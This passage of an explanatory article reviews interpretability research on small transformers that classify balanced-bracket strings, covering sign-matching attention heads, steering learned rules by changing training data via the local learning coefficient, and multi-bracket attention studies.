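The sign-matching pattern suggests an explanation. In `())(()`, the only violation is at position 3, and a sign-matching head gives it little attention. If the network rejects strings by collecting, at [END], evidence of violations, this head would collect mostly from positions without violations. A head with equal weights would give position 3 one-eighth of its attention, counting [BEGIN] and [END], and so would collect more evidence of the violation.

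This doesn't explain why networks with sign-matching heads tend to follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning that rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They do not think the heads are left over from early training, because such heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay.

The result also depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads. When they used training strings instead of unseen ones, flattening the attention tended to lower the score for both types of head. This is partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training strings switched to favouring violations on unseen ones.

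Flattening the attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on strings like those used in training. Classifying these strings only requires comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which a network can do with equal attention. A hand-built network by Yang and colleagues shows that equal attention can also be enough to check the full nesting rule.

The harm on ordinary strings also correlated weakly with the harm on unseen strings, at 0.24. Li and colleagues infer that a network may have backup methods that work on familiar strings but fail on others. Redwood's swapping tests used only random strings, so they could also underestimate the importance of a component that matters mainly on difficult strings.

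In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does dance" into "Does my dog dance?" The presence of a head that attends to the main auxiliary verb predicted whether a model would move the right verb in more complicated sentences, but disabling these heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because these heads neither helped nor harmed the models, the researchers present the harmful sign-matching heads as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

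### Changing the rule by changing the data

Even if a network's rule depends partly on chance, a researcher might be able to make one rule more likely. George Wang and Daniel Murfet, of the research group Timaeus, tried this in *Patterning* by changing the training strings. They used 30 of the 270 networks to decide which strings to add. All 30 had two or three layers, four heads per layer and a weight decay of 0.001.

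The method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. λ is low if many of the weights could change without the network getting more answers wrong, and high if small changes soon cause mistakes.

A result from Bayesian statistics says that, when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable. To a first approximation, the odds in favour of the nesting rule over the equal-count rule include the factor

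n^(λ_E − λ_N),

where n is the number of training examples, λ_E belongs to the equal-count solution and λ_N to the nesting solution. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 3.4. Networks do not learn by Bayesian statistics, and Wang and Murfet describe the link between the two as a hypothesis.

They then needed to know how each training string affects the two coefficients. For a string x, let χ_N(x) be the amount by which giving x more weight in training raises λ_N, and let χ_E(x) be the same for λ_E. Strings for which

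χ_E(x) − χ_N(x)

is large and positive should push training towards the nesting rule. Strings for which it is large and negative should push it towards the equal-count rule.

Wang and Murfet estimated these values for 1,024 training strings by making small random changes to a network's weights and recording how its loss varied. They used the three networks that scored highest on the unseen strings, all at about 91%, to represent the nesting rule, and the three that scored lowest, between 0% and 11%, to represent the equal-count rule.

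Wang and Murfet expected that having more "almost nested" strings would favour the equal-count rule, and that having more "almost equal" strings would favour the nesting rule. "Almost nested" strings are balanced except for two extra `)` at the end, as in `(()())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two more of one bracket than the other, and the counter is below zero at least as often as above it, as in `)))(()`.

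Neither kind shows the network that equal totals are not enough. Every added string has unequal totals, so both rules reject it.

For the first new dataset, the researchers removed 36,600 of the 100,000 unbalanced strings at random and replaced them with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the second, they added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They report removing 67,100 strings to make room, which does not match the 76,000 they added, so they may have swapped two digits. They then trained 100 networks on each new dataset and another 100 on the original data.

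| Training data | Average score on unseen strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The almost equal strings moved the average the other way, but by less. Many networks had scores between those the two rules would give, so an average of 49.7% doesn't mean that half the networks followed the nesting rule.

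The almost nested strings may have had a larger effect because they are rare in the original data. Only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal.

The researchers also used 15 of the original networks to check whether λ had changed as they intended. The almost nested strings raised it for networks that followed the nesting rule and hardly changed it for the others, as planned. The almost equal strings were supposed to raise it for networks that followed the equal-count rule, but they lowered it for all the networks, most of all for those that followed the nesting rule. This still favoured the nesting rule, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

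The experiment shows that a network's method can depend on details of the training data that don't affect which rule is correct. Redwood's data included strings that other models had misclassified, and a different selection might have produced a different arrangement of heads, even if accuracy stayed the same.

### A bracket task that needs more than counting

The averaging in Redwood's network suits a task with one kind of bracket. With several kinds, a network that has to close a bracket must identify which kind was opened last, and it can't do that from the number of open brackets.

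Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained networks on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. These networks have two layers with one head each, and predict the next token instead of classifying whole strings. When the next token should be a closing bracket, the second-layer head gives at least 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket.

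The researchers blocked that one connection in networks trained on harder versions of the task. For brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened, accuracy fell by about 97 percentage points. Blocking a randomly chosen connection instead reduced it by about 1 point.

Sharma and colleagues could also read the nesting depth from the networks' activations with a linear formula. But removing the directions this formula used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions. Depth may still matter, since other experiments suggested that the second head uses it to find the correct opening bracket.

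In Redwood's network, both tests rely on the depth-like signal from head 0.0. In these networks, the exact position of one earlier bracket matters far more. The difference probably comes from the task, since a classifier has to check whether every bracket has a partner, while these networks have to find one particular partner.

Transformers can also do such tasks without attending sharply to the right bracket. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can handle nested brackets even when the attention pattern in one of its layers is close to random. They also found that ordinary training produces very different solutions, so they warn that conclusions drawn from a single head or weight matrix can be misleading. Redwood's account is less likely to mislead in this way than one based on attention patterns alone, because the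 researchers also swapped activations throughout the network.

### How far Redwood's findings carry over

The closest thing to an independent repeat is a tutorial published by HackerNoon and based on the ARENA exercises. It trains a bracket classifier with three layers, two heads per layer and no causal mask, but leaves the study of the network's internals to a promised third part. The network would be an awkward comparison anyway, because the code uses the same block three times. All three layers therefore share one set of weights, so the first and last layers could not develop separate heads for averaging and for finding failures.

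Without a direct replication, the best evidence is what other networks have in common with Redwood's. Averaging is the step that other networks are most likely to learn too, since Bhattamishra et al. and Gao et al. both found versions of it in networks trained on other tasks.

Whether a network checks the order of the brackets depends more on its training data and its number of layers. Redwood's data included thousands of strings that a network could get right only by checking the order, so another network that reached 99.99% on the same data would need some version of that check. It might not have a counterpart to head 2.1, though. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, about a third of the networks that rejected most of the unseen strings had no violation-detecting or sign-matching head.

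Researchers can test whether a weakness found in one network appears in others. The extra opening brackets that Gao and colleagues used to confuse their model also confused similarly capable models trained without the restriction on their weights. To run a similar test on the bracket classifier, researchers could train several networks on Redwood's data from different starting weights, then give them all strings with a single faint dip in elevation. If the networks failed on the same strings, that would suggest they share a weakness caused by averaging, even if different heads do the work in each network.
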